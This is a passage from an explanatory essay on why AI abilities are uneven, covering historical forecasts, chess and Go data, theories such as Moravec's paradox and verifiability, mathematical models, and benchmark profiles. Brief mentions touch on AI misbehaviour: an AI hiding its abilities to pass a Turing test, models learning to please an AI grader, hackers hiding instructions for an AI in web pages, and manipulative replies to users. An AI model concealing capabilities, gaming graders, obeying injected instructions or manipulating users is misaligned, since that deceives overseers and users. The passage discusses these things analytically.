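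Aschenbrenner's comparisons of GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-schooler are harder to defend. GPT-2 could not climb stairs or learn a new game in minutes, as a preschooler can. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the GPT-4 comparison the first "leap of faith" in his argument.

Aschenbrenner admitted that GPT-4 was "somewhat uneven", but he thought most of its gaps came from the model being "hobbled", for example by having no tools or no chance to work through a problem step by step. He wrote that the raw intelligence was mostly there. This makes the chart difficult to refute, because he could blame almost any failure on hobbling. His explanation can still be tested on individual gaps. If a gap closes when developers give a model better tools, he was right about that gap, and if it stays open through several rounds of such improvements, he was probably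 wrong. Metz found that many of the weaknesses people noticed in 2024 had gone by 2026, which counts in Aschenbrenner's favour.

Other people wanted to give up such charts altogether. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* (2025) cites Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write computer code and speak dozens of languages but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. The post argues that no human upbringing could produce such a combination, so people and AI don't belong on a single scale.

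One reader who replied to the post tried the same task on o3, an OpenAI model released the day after the post, and it got the number right. Another pointed out that a person who had to say exactly 269 words aloud, without counting, would struggle too. A third agreed that abilities were "spiky" but expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If so, a single line would describe the overall change well enough, though it wouldn't accurately describe any individual model along the way.

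That reply seems right that the two sides disagree mostly about how long AI would remain strong in some domains and weak in others. If that stage were short enough, the single scale would be a useful simplification.

### How Yudkowsky held both views

Yudkowsky, who had denied in 2002 that an AI would have a humanlike balance of abilities, also drew the best-known version of the single scale. He saw no conflict between the two. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he wrote that "most possible intelligences are not balanced" in the way that humans are. He also predicted that an AI would improve itself very quickly once it passed a certain point, probably well before it could write its own textbook on AI. On this view, an AI's abilities could be very uneven before that point without contradicting the scale, because all of them would soon be far above ours.

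Yudkowsky meant "quickly" by a computer's standards. A processor running at two billion steps per second gets through about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁷ in two years. He considered both periods short, and said that his argument would still work if the rapid phase took two years. He also expected it to take some number of years to bring an AI to the critical point, so his view allowed for the durable infrahuman systems he had described in 2002.

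Yudkowsky came close to a dated prediction in March 2016, in a comment on a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan. In the post, Caplan accepted that AIs would not automatically be nice, but saw no reason to believe they would gain abilities very rapidly. He wrote that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars before his younger son was old enough to drive in ten years' time. He also complained that Yudkowsky talked about possibilities without giving a probability and a date.

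Yudkowsky replied that nobody could name the year in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, though his own plans seemed to assume it would arrive in 8 to 40 years, between 2024 and 2056. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if ordinary life were still going on two years after an AGI passed a "no-holds-barred" Turing test, covering every human ability that an examiner can check in an hour's conversation. He would be nearly as surprised if the world lasted long enough for any machine to pass, because "an AGI needs to be strictly superhuman to pass as human."

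He didn't explain that last remark, but it follows from his views about balance. An examiner with an hour and no rules can look for anything that a person can do in conversation and the machine can't, so the machine passes only once the weakest of those abilities reaches human level. If its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours, most of its other abilities will be above human level by then, and it will have to hide them, perhaps by pretending to be slow at arithmetic. This is the surplus that Grace described in 2014, limited to what can come up in conversation. If programming is part of the surplus, the machine may be able to improve itself by the time it passes, and two years would be a long time.

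Like Grace's argument, this one doesn't say how large the surplus would be. That omission matters more for language models because they learn by predicting what comes next in human writing, which pushes them directly towards sounding like people. Such a system might pass for human while being less superhuman elsewhere than a machine engineers designed from first principles.

Since 2023 at the latest, people have been able to hold long, fluent conversations with AI models, and ordinary life has continued for more than two years since. Yudkowsky's test was much stricter than fluent conversation, so this doesn't refute him. An examiner could have exposed Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 by asking it to write exactly 269 words. No one can identify the day a system fully met his condition, so it isn't clear that the two years have started.

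We learn little from his test about the systems that did arrive, because it measures a machine by its weakest conversational ability, and a mixed system can become very important while that ability is still poor. Caplan's scepticism has also held up poorly, since self-driving cars were already carrying passengers when his ten years ended in 2026.

### Hanson and Armstrong against a single scale

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what minds consist of. Yudkowsky believed intelligence was mostly architecture, the general design that allows a mind to learn. Hanson thought much more of it might be content, the mass of particular knowledge and skills that a mind has accumulated. He expected a capable AI to be a large, intricate system of many separate parts, which many people would improve over a long time.

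If Hanson was right, each ability would improve as somebody supplied the pieces for it, and some would get their pieces decades before others. Increasing a single quantity would not improve them all. Yudkowsky argued that the human mind has so many visible flaws that an AI could surpass it just by correcting them. Hanson answered that someone can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

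Language models have borne out part of each position. One general design learns law, chemistry and programming, which supports Yudkowsky's position. But it learns them from a vast amount of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, divides the credit similarly. The commenter writes that developers keep discarding old systems instead of building on them, which would have surprised Hanson, but that the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly didn't produce new knowledge. That last point is out of date, because AI models have since produced new results in mathematics.

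Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the idea of a single scale. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), he observed that AI researchers had been thinking about general intelligence since the field began and had been repeatedly disappointed. Computers had mastered chess without anything that looked like understanding, and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without being good at much else. He concluded that people should lower their estimate of how feasible general intelligence was, though he still thought it possible.

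His post includes a small model in which a mind has three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the three scores multiplied together. Multiplying favours balance, because one low score drags down the whole product. Minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) would have powers of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. If all three are equally hard to build, the most lopsided mind is still the best one to build.

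Armstrong added that joining two specialists might work badly. If combining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) gave only (21, 21, 5), the power would be 2,205, less than either specialist had alone. The numbers are invented, so the model shows only that specialised minds could win. Whether they would depends on how hard each kind of mind is to build.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on the post, used evidence from evolution to suggest that a general mind that specialises later seems to be a good way to get specialists. People can train as chemical engineers or programmers, and no species of natural-born chemical engineers has evolved to compete with them. Armstrong replied that a little understanding and planning may help a lot, while more of it may add little. He also noted that human abilities are correlated because of how human brains work, and that an AI's abilities might not be.

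Dai was closer to right than Armstrong about how to build specialists. Developers now train one large model on nearly everything and then refine it, rather than joining a social program to a scientific one. But Armstrong's conclusion doesn't depend on that point. He suggested that the most effective and dangerous AI might have only minimal general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow ability. Unlike Hall, he expected a very uneven machine to matter a great deal.

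### How long machines took to cross the human range

Katja Grace used records of actual machines to test the idea that the village idiot and Einstein are close together on the scale of intelligence. If the human range is that small, a program that enters it should soon pass the best humans. Grace found in 2015 that chess programs had spent about four decades beating better and better players, and backgammon programs about two.

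She worked out the chess figure more carefully in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Chess players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A beginner is rated about 800 and a professional about 2,200. A program written in 1957 seems to have played at about 800, so computers were at beginner level almost as soon as they could play a complete game. They took 49 years to cross the human range, until a program called Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006, above Kasparov's 2,851 and every human rating since.

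The starting point is uncertain. It comes from a graph in one of Moravec's books, and Grace couldn't find his source. Another graph shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950, which would make the crossing longer. The end point is more certain. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which follows the best program on each year's rating list, has computers passing the human level by 2005. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 doesn't settle the date, since one match doesn't prove that a machine has the higher rating.

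Chess programs also passed the level of the world champion at roughly the same speed as they had passed the level of a club player. The best program's rating rose by about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and by about 47 points a year from then until July 2020, when the leading program was rated 3,558.

Other tasks gave a range of results, which AI Impacts collected.

| Task | Human range crossed | Time taken |
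|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Backgammon | Weak player to superhuman | About 20 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Alexander once took Go as proof that Yudkowsky was right. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, and in 2016 a program beat the champion Lee Sedol. Alexander changed his mind when he saw Grace's longer record, in which Go programs had mostly improved gradually.

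Slate Star Codex considers uneven ability as one explanation. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any human driver but copes worse than people do with ice or an animal running into the road. Its average ability might stay within the human range for years even though hardly any of its individual skills do. Alexander found it suspicious that such averages fell in the human range so often. A reader replied that people only hold contests when both sides have a chance, and that nobody races a human against a spreadsheet. Another reader pointed out that this explains why the contests are close, but not why machines then take decades to get from the level of the weakest players to that of the strongest.

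There are good reasons not to apply the chess figure directly to general intelligence. A commenter on Grace's 2015 article pointed out that a chess master differs from a beginner mainly in having practised for years, so the 49 years may reflect the effect of training more than the gap between a dull mind and a brilliant one. Grace herself raised a second doubt. Doubling a chess program's computing power adds 30 to 60 Elo points, whereas by her very rough estimate doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. An AI that worked more like a brain might therefore cross the human range faster.

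In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the level of the village idiot to that of Einstein, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He still believed in the vast space above both. He also pointed out that this period was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024.

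The length of the crossing depends on when a system with uneven abilities counts as having reached the village idiot's level. Counting from o1, AI took at most about two years to start producing mathematical results that were new to professional mathematicians. That is hundreds of times longer than the single night in Alexander's illustration, but much shorter than the 49 years that chess programs took. The figure applies only to mathematics, and household robots have not reached the village idiot's level in the same time.

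## Theories of why artificial abilities are uneven, and whether the causes last

Explaining why AI has advanced so much faster in mathematics than in housework would also help predict how long its abilities will stay uneven, because a gap should close once its cause is gone. Researchers have looked for causes in human evolution, in how engineers train AI systems, and in the situations where people use them.

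### Skills that evolution had time to improve

The oldest explanation for this unevenness is mostly about human abilities. Moravec wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that computers had been most disappointing at what people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. At the time, he blamed much of this on hardware, because he thought his machines were at least a hundred thousand times too slow to match human nerves.

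Moravec later added a reason why people are so hard to match at seeing and moving. Animals have needed these skills to survive for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made the brain circuits for them very efficient. Abstract reasoning, by contrast, may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec thought that the brain is badly organised for it, and that people hadn't noticed how poor they are at it because they had no competition before computers. On this account, it is easier for a machine to match people at reasoning than at seeing.

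Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI, that a skill's evolutionary age can't be the whole explanation. Communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil proposes that, for natural selection to have improved a skill greatly, the skill must also have made a large difference to survival or reproduction. An animal gains little from communicating well if its companions communicate badly, so natural selection did little to improve communication until human culture took off.

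Erdil also disagrees with Moravec's claim in *Mind Children* that the brain's sensory and motor regions contain a billion years of experience. The human genome holds less than one gigabyte, while storing one byte for each of the brain's connections, of which there are about 100 trillion, would take 100 terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to specify our skills directly, and evolution could supply only a general design for the brain, a way of learning and some basic instincts. If that is right, robots mainly lack an efficient way of learning to see and move, and engineers may find one without copying a billion years of experience.

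This version of the theory gives a rule of thumb for predicting which tasks machines will take over first. People differ little in traits that natural selection has strongly optimized, such as metabolic efficiency, which doesn't vary tenfold between people, but they differ enormously in abilities it hasn't, such as mathematical research. So the further the best people are ahead of ordinary people with the same training, the sooner machines should take over the task. Erdil used this rule, along with the supply of training data, to place the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novels and music among the early tasks, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons among the late ones.

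The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find the easy ones dull and the hard ones hopeless, so they mostly discuss tasks where people and computers differ, which makes the difference seem like a general rule. This is a good objection to the idea that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, but it hardly weakens the forecast of uneven abilities, which requires only that some tasks are easy for one and hard for the other.

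The essay also cites computer vision, once a standard example of what machines couldn't do. Around 2012, deep learning, a method of training large artificial neural networks, made machines much better at recognising objects. Researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, so an old skill can suddenly become much easier for machines. But the breakthrough also needed graphics chips far more powerful than anything he had, and he had always said that a lack of computing power was holding machines back.

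### What people have written down

Even a skill that evolved recently can be hard to teach a machine if there is nothing to teach it from. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains, so they get practice at whatever people have written down. That includes vast quantities of code but very little about how firmly to hold an egg.

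A rough comparison with the brain suggests that learning methods matter as well as data. Erdil estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second, about as many as an H100, a chip that many AI companies use. A person lives for roughly a billion seconds before the age of 30, so learning to be an adult takes between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least that many operations to learn, and far more data than a person does. If their learning methods had been as good as the brain's, they would have been superhuman. They weren't, so at least some of their methods must have been worse.

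In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) combines the two causes to predict that AI should reach human level first at tasks where it has a large advantage in data and only a small disadvantage in its method of learning.

Researchers could use robots to tell the two causes apart. If the main problem is a shortage of data, robots should improve much as language models did once a company has recorded millions of hours of them at work. If it is instead that people inherit a better way of learning to move, those robots would still need far more practice than a child.

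### Practice that a computer can mark

After learning from text, leading models go through a further stage called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a computer can easily check. Karpathy described it as a major new stage of training in his review of the year 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes.

Suppose the task is to prove a theorem in Lean, the language of the Riemann proof. The model writes 100 attempts, and the Lean checker accepts three. The training program then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in those three and less likely to repeat the steps in the other 97. On a similar theorem, perhaps ten of 100 attempts succeed, and the engineers can move on to harder theorems. Nobody has to read the proofs, so the cycle can run continuously on a huge number of problems. According to Karpathy, models develop strategies that look like reasoning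 during this training, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

Suppose the task is to plan a wedding for 120 guests, and the model writes 100 plans. A program can confirm that the tables seat 120 people and that the costs fit the budget, but it can't check whether the guests will enjoy themselves. Somebody would have to hold 100 weddings to find out. Engineers could ask professional planners to rate the plans on paper, but that is slow and the planners would disagree. They could ask another AI to rate them, but then the model would learn to write whatever that AI rates highly. The model would probably become excellent at seating and budgets but improve little at everything else.

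In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties of a task that make this training easier, and the two examples differ greatly on them.

| Property | Proof in Lean | Wedding plan |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what counts as a good answer | Yes | No, tastes differ |
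| Checking an answer takes seconds | Usually | No, the wedding is months away |
| A computer can check many answers at once | Yes | Only details such as cost |
| The score closely reflects quality | Yes | No, rain can spoil a good plan |
| It is easy to rank the answers | No, a proof passes or fails | Only on details such as cost |

Proofs lack the last property, but Wei notes that averaging passes and failures over many examples produces a graded score. In a post that Willison (2025) also quotes, Karpathy described a similar idea in terms of practice, where a learner has to be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward for success.

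A task can be hard to do but easy to verify. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and very little time to check, whereas anyone can invent a diet in a moment, but finding out whether it works would take years. So a model could be superhuman at puzzles and still give poor advice about diet.

This theory gives the same prediction as the evolutionary one for proofs, but not for novels. Erdil expects AI to write good novels early, because writing fiction is a recent skill, some people are far better at it than others, and there are plenty of novels to learn from. Wei's rule implies that good novels should come late, because a novel takes hours to read and readers disagree about which ones are good.

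Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark would be unlikely to become popular if it were hard to score. The record therefore contains few tasks that are hard to verify, so it can't show how far AI lags on them. People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing for it, for example by writing tests before anyone writes the program, so the boundary between verifiable tasks and the rest depends partly on how much of this work people have done.

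### Context, opponents and physical work

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists ease of verification and three other causes of unevenness.

One possible cause is that the context of some tasks is harder to put into text. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model, but a colleague of Toner's who manages the centre's finances could not do the same with her job, because it involves several awkward university websites, guidance that is partly out of date, and knowing whom to ask when a rule doesn't seem to fit. Toner doubts that a model built to handle this would be much use anywhere else.

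A brilliant accountant would also struggle in that job on the first morning, but could learn how things work by spending a month asking around. So the gap is partly a matter of access, which Aschenbrenner would call "hobbling", and partly a matter of the ability to learn on the job.

Another cause is that somebody may be trying to make the system fail. A research team that uses AI wants it to succeed, but a company that connects it to the open web has to deal with hackers, who may hide instructions for the AI in a web page, and an army has an enemy that wants to fool it. The same model could therefore be good enough for a laboratory but useless in a war. A capability profile based on tests without an adversary will overstate what the model can do in hostile settings.

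Toner's remaining cause is the difference between mental and physical tasks. Many people now define human-level AI as AI that can do nearly all mental tasks, and she points out that this definition already assumes a very uneven machine. She also thinks the line between mental and physical tasks is blurred. An event planner can do most of the job by video call, but will do it worse without walking around the venue. Robots can already run some chemistry experiments that involve mixing powders and liquids and measuring the results. But Toner's husband, a chemist, builds his own parts in a machine shop, and when she last visited his laboratory, one of the instruments had a takeaway container taped to it. A senior colleague with 40 or 50 years of experience with such equipment could give him useful advice over video, but Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI doing that well without the same experience.

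These causes often affect the same jobs. Event planning, for example, is hard to verify, depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, and is partly physical. This overlap makes it difficult to know which cause is responsible for poor performance, and removing only one might not help much.

### Two mathematical models of uneven abilities

Gans's bridge, with its pylons and sagging planks, illustrates a more precise model. He arranges all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at certain points, which are scattered at random with an average of λ per unit of length. Between those points the right answer varies unpredictably, and the AI estimates it by drawing a straight line between the known answers on either side. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is d(X − d)/X. This is zero at either end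 and largest in the middle, and it averages X/6 over the gap.

The average gap has length 1/λ, but a task chosen at random is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the gap it falls in has an average length of 2/λ. The average error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the error for a gap of average length. Users who can't tell which answers are reliable should not use the AI at all if that average is more than they can tolerate. Someone who could see the likely error on each task in advance would always find some tasks worth giving to the AI.

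Gans represents every general improvement in AI, whether from more data or a larger model, as an increase in λ. If λ rises tenfold, the average error falls to a tenth. But the standard deviation of the gaps always equals their average length, so the gaps remain just as uneven relative to that average. Gans suggests this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

His result doesn't imply that the mixed stage will last, because his model includes no people to compare the AI with. Suppose a person makes the same error on every task, equal to the AI's average error at the start. Gans's formulas then imply that the AI begins below human level on about 38% of tasks. Doubling λ reduces that share to about 12%. Increasing λ tenfold reduces it to less than one task in 100,000, which practically ends the mixed stage even though the AI's relative unevenness hasn't changed.

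That conclusion depends on new knowledge being spread evenly along the line. Gans notes that real coverage varies, so some regions could remain difficult even for very large models. Training that concentrates on verifiable tasks might have this effect. He also uses a single line of tasks to keep the mathematics simple, and assumes that the AI always makes the best possible guess from what it knows. The model would be hard to test directly because λ stands for training data, memorised examples and anything else that makes an AI's answers reliable.

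In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Peng Wei (2026) calculate what share of each small training step goes to each of a model's abilities. (Peng Wei is not Jason Wei.) The total amount of change is limited, so if proofs take a larger share, the theory guarantees less improvement in everything else. The exception is when two abilities rely on the same internal features, because training one then also improves the other.

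They use the model to explain why some abilities fall behind. Suppose long-term planning makes up 1% of what the training rewards, and the other 99% does nothing to improve it. Planning will then improve about a hundredth as fast as it would if the training rewarded only planning.

Part of this theory is nearly circular. Shu and Wei define an ability's share by how much that ability changes at each step, so it is no surprise that abilities with unequal shares improve unequally. Their predictions are more informative, but Shu and Wei have not tested them. One is that unequal shares early in training should predict later unevenness better than model size does. Another is that adding an explicit goal for a neglected ability should revive it. They also acknowledge that there is no single correct way to divide a model's behaviour into abilities, and a different division would produce different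 shares.

### Strange minds and specialists

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect unevenness on broader grounds. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so they reject a single scale of intelligence. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". Even an octopus, which is quite strange to us, has a body and has to find food and a mate, as our ancestors did. AI has a different structure and history, so they expect different things to be easy for it.

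Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that normally recognises the object gets it badly wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study which found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. This counts against some critics' view that the errors showed the programs understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence just because optical illusions fool them. They warn against judging a system's overall ability from one bizarre failure or one impressive success.

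Their argument is a good reason to expect AI's profile to differ from ours. They go further and say that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI's architecture differs from the human one. But a calculator works very differently from a person and is still better at every multiplication. How much each task should count matters only if each side is better at something, because a machine that was better at every task people care about would be ahead under any weighting.

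Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, give a reason to doubt that one system could excel at everything in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They rely partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of learning is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if a program has to guess the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, and every string is equally likely, any rule for guessing will be right half the time on average. A method can do better only if it suits the particular problems it is used on.

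Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a system with limited resources does best by concentrating on a few tasks. They also point to negative transfer, in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another. Their example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that an AI that also folded laundry could predict protein shapes as well.

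Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that people are specialists, since even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is poor at chess compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Musk agreed with him. In their view, a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under realistic limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

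Neither side of that exchange shows whether one machine could beat people at everything people do. Most of the problems the theorem covers are as meaningless as random strings of digits. Useful tasks have much more in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. They also allow that a general system could match the specialists if it sent different questions to different specialised parts of itself, as some large models already do. A general system that beat people at everything would end the mixed stage even if AlphaFold were still better at proteins.

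### Whether the gaps will close

Toner describes a common argument that unevenness will fade because AI, once it can do AI research, will be able to fix whatever AI is bad at. The causes above make this argument more plausible. An AI that is very good at programming could build tests, simulations and practice exercises for thousands of subjects that human engineers never had time for. It could also search for better learning methods, where, by Erdil's reasoning, the brain still has an advantage.

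Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its developers release it, could close other gaps. Such a model could spend a month learning a job by asking people at Georgetown questions, as a new employee would. Nobody would have to write down the whole job or find a way to grade the work automatically.

People who assumed that AI's current weaknesses would last have often been wrong. Erdil gives the example of Frey and Osborne, who wrote in 2013 that what computers could do ultimately depended on programmers writing rules for every contingency. Deep learning soon removed that requirement. Erdil also reproduces the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do, which does not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

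Erdil estimates the chance that researchers will soon find a learning method as good as the brain's. He assumes the search will take more computing power than AI developers had used by 2025, which he puts at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, but no more than 10⁴⁵ operations, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. He treats each power of ten in that range as equally likely. If developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a chance of 16% to 20%. Erdil halves this to about 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be higher because engineers can make up for a worse method with more computing power. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely.

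The unevenness may last because some of these causes would also affect automated researchers. Much of AI research produces scores, so an AI doing it would probably make the fastest progress on abilities that are easy to score. To build a test for wedding plans, for example, it would first have to know what makes a good wedding. Some experiments, such as finding out whether a diet works, also take a long time however clever the researcher is. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* similarly argues that an AI can't write millions of legal arguments and immediately find out which ones are good, and that its medical reasoning is limited by existing medical knowledge.

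Toner accepts that AI may eventually be better than people at everything, and that those who expect automated research to fill the gaps in its abilities may be right. But she thinks the period before then matters a great deal. Some people expect a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could replace an office employee without any change to the workplace. Toner suspects that uneven systems will have transformed everything else by the time one arrives. She compares this to mixing hot and cold fluids, which eventually reach the same temperature but have very hot and very cold spots for a long time. She therefore wants people to work now on using AI for safety research and for defence against cyberattacks and biological threats, so that these abilities don't lag behind.

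The two sides therefore disagree mainly about timing. The most direct test would be to fix a list of tasks and track the share on which the best general-purpose model still does worse than people.

The way particular gaps close would also help show whether the unevenness will last. If AI improves at wedding planning, law and business strategy only after someone finds a way to grade the answers, tasks that nobody can grade will probably continue to lag. But if AI improves in those three areas about as fast as it does in mathematics, even though nobody has found a way to grade the answers, then training on tasks that can be graded must also be teaching more general skills.

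An employer could test continual learning by giving a model the same first month as a new employee, with access to the same people and documents, and comparing how much each improved. If the model's work was no better at the end, the model would still depend on what its developers had chosen to teach it.

Some people expect automated research to fill the gaps in AI's abilities. This prediction can be tested by measuring how long AI's weakest important abilities take to reach human level once AI does most AI research. If they catch up within a year or two, the prediction will have been right. If robots still can't tidy an unfamiliar kitchen ten years after AI takes over most of the research, a shortage of researchers was probably not what held them back.

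## What benchmark scores show about the profile of AI abilities

Developers test each new model on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems with each other or with people. Most benchmarks cover a single subject, so a high score on one and a low score on another may only mean that the second was harder. To tell whether a model's abilities are uneven, researchers have to measure many of them and find a fair way to compare them.

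### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with humans using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people large collections of tests and working out which results tend to go together. The theory divides human thinking into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and each of those into narrower ones. The paper leaves out physical skills and scores ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, using tasks that a well-educated adult should be able to do.

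| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

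Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which includes tasks such as summarising the ending of a draft novel that the user shared the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this problem to amnesia. Yet GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, including calculus. Educated adults can do both, so the contrast is evidence that AI abilities are uneven.

Between 2023 and 2025 the average score rose from 2.7 to 5.7, but the profile became no more even. The standard deviation of the ten scores went from 2.7 to 3.1. Seven abilities improved, while the scores for speed and the two kinds of long-term memory did not change.

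The table also doesn't show how strong the best abilities are. The skill of an educated adult is enough for the maximum 10 points, so a model that could prove famous theorems would get the same mathematics score as GPT-5.

The totals are less informative than the individual scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that although the psychological theory has nothing to do with AI, people still had to choose how to adapt the tests for machines and how much each ability should count. GPT-5 would score 63% if memory storage didn't count and 32% if it made up half the total. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile.

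They also warn that developers can use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses. A model with no lasting memory can still discuss yesterday's work if the software pastes yesterday's conversation into today's prompt. This is expensive, and it stops working when a job builds up weeks of material. On short jobs, though, the user may never notice the lack of memory, so a score of zero on the memory test doesn't always mean the model will fail in use.

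### Eight abilities in six models

Prunty and colleagues used existing benchmarks instead of human psychological tests. They collected 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks and had two AI models rate how much each question demanded of various abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. Most adults should be able to meet a level 1 demand, but only a small minority should be able to meet one at level 5. The researchers started with 18 abilities, dropped two because the models' ratings of them didn't agree, and merged others that the same questions tended to require, which left eight. They then built an ability profile for each of six Google and OpenAI models from its right and wrong answers.

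Most questions require several abilities, so the researchers had to infer which one was too weak when a model answered incorrectly. If a model fails questions that require a little knowledge and a lot of keeping track of hidden objects, but correctly answers others that require far more knowledge and no tracking, then tracking is probably the weak ability. Applying this reasoning to thousands of questions gives an estimated level for each ability.

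| Ability | Average estimated level | Correct answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (factual knowledge) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (particular events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning (causes, and uses of objects) | 1.22 | 56.8% |
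| Object permanence (things out of sight) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

All six models were strong and weak in much the same abilities, and scores varied more between abilities than between models. The biggest exception was planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next-best model scored 2.37.

The percentages are much closer together than the estimated levels, so the estimates depend heavily on the statistical method. The method assumes that a model's weakest relevant ability is the main limit on its performance on a question. Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated models with known profiles, and it recovered the pattern of strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92. But the simulated models fit the same assumption, and real ones may not. The researchers also defined the levels separately for each ability, so a 4 in language isn't necessarily as impressive as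 a 4 in planning. No people took the tests, so the results can't show which abilities are above human level.

With those limits in mind, the order of the abilities fits Moravec's forecast fairly well. The models did well on tests of knowledge and poorly on tests of reasoning about objects, even though nearly all the tests were in writing and none involved a robot. The order fits Drexler's forecast less well, because he thought engineering might come before the social skills needed for conversation, and social cognition ranked second in these results.

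That second place may overstate the models' ability. Prunty and colleagues warn that published tests of social understanding are probably in the training data, so a model may recognise the type of question without working out what anyone in the story believes. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) lists social reasoning and emotional intelligence among the abilities that AI still lacks, and cites cases of tone-deaf and manipulative replies to users. The high ranking and the reported weakness could both be accurate, because answering a written question about an embarrassed guest is easier than noticing that the person you are talking to is embarrassed.

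### A common factor

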